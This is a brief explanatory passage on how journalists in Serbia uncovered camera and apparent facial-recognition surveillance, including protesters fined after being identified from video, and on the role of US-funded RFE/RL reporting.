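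In Serbia, reporters have usually found the systems first. BIRN found them on buses in Novi Sad, and Privacy International's *Serbia’s Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns* summarises BIRN's later finding that surveillance in schools, hospitals and public transport is outpacing legal safeguards. RFE/RL saw dozens of fines mailed to protesters, stating that the recipients had been identified from video footage. Some of the protesters said no officer had checked their papers. The ministry had denied using facial recognition.

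Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) depends on funding from the US Congress, which the Trump administration tried to cut off in March 2025. Its reporting is one of the few cases in which American funding led directly to public knowledge of a foreign surveillance system. Even here, the reporting did not get any cameras removed, but it gave Serbian lawyers and deputies evidence that the ministry had refused to provide.
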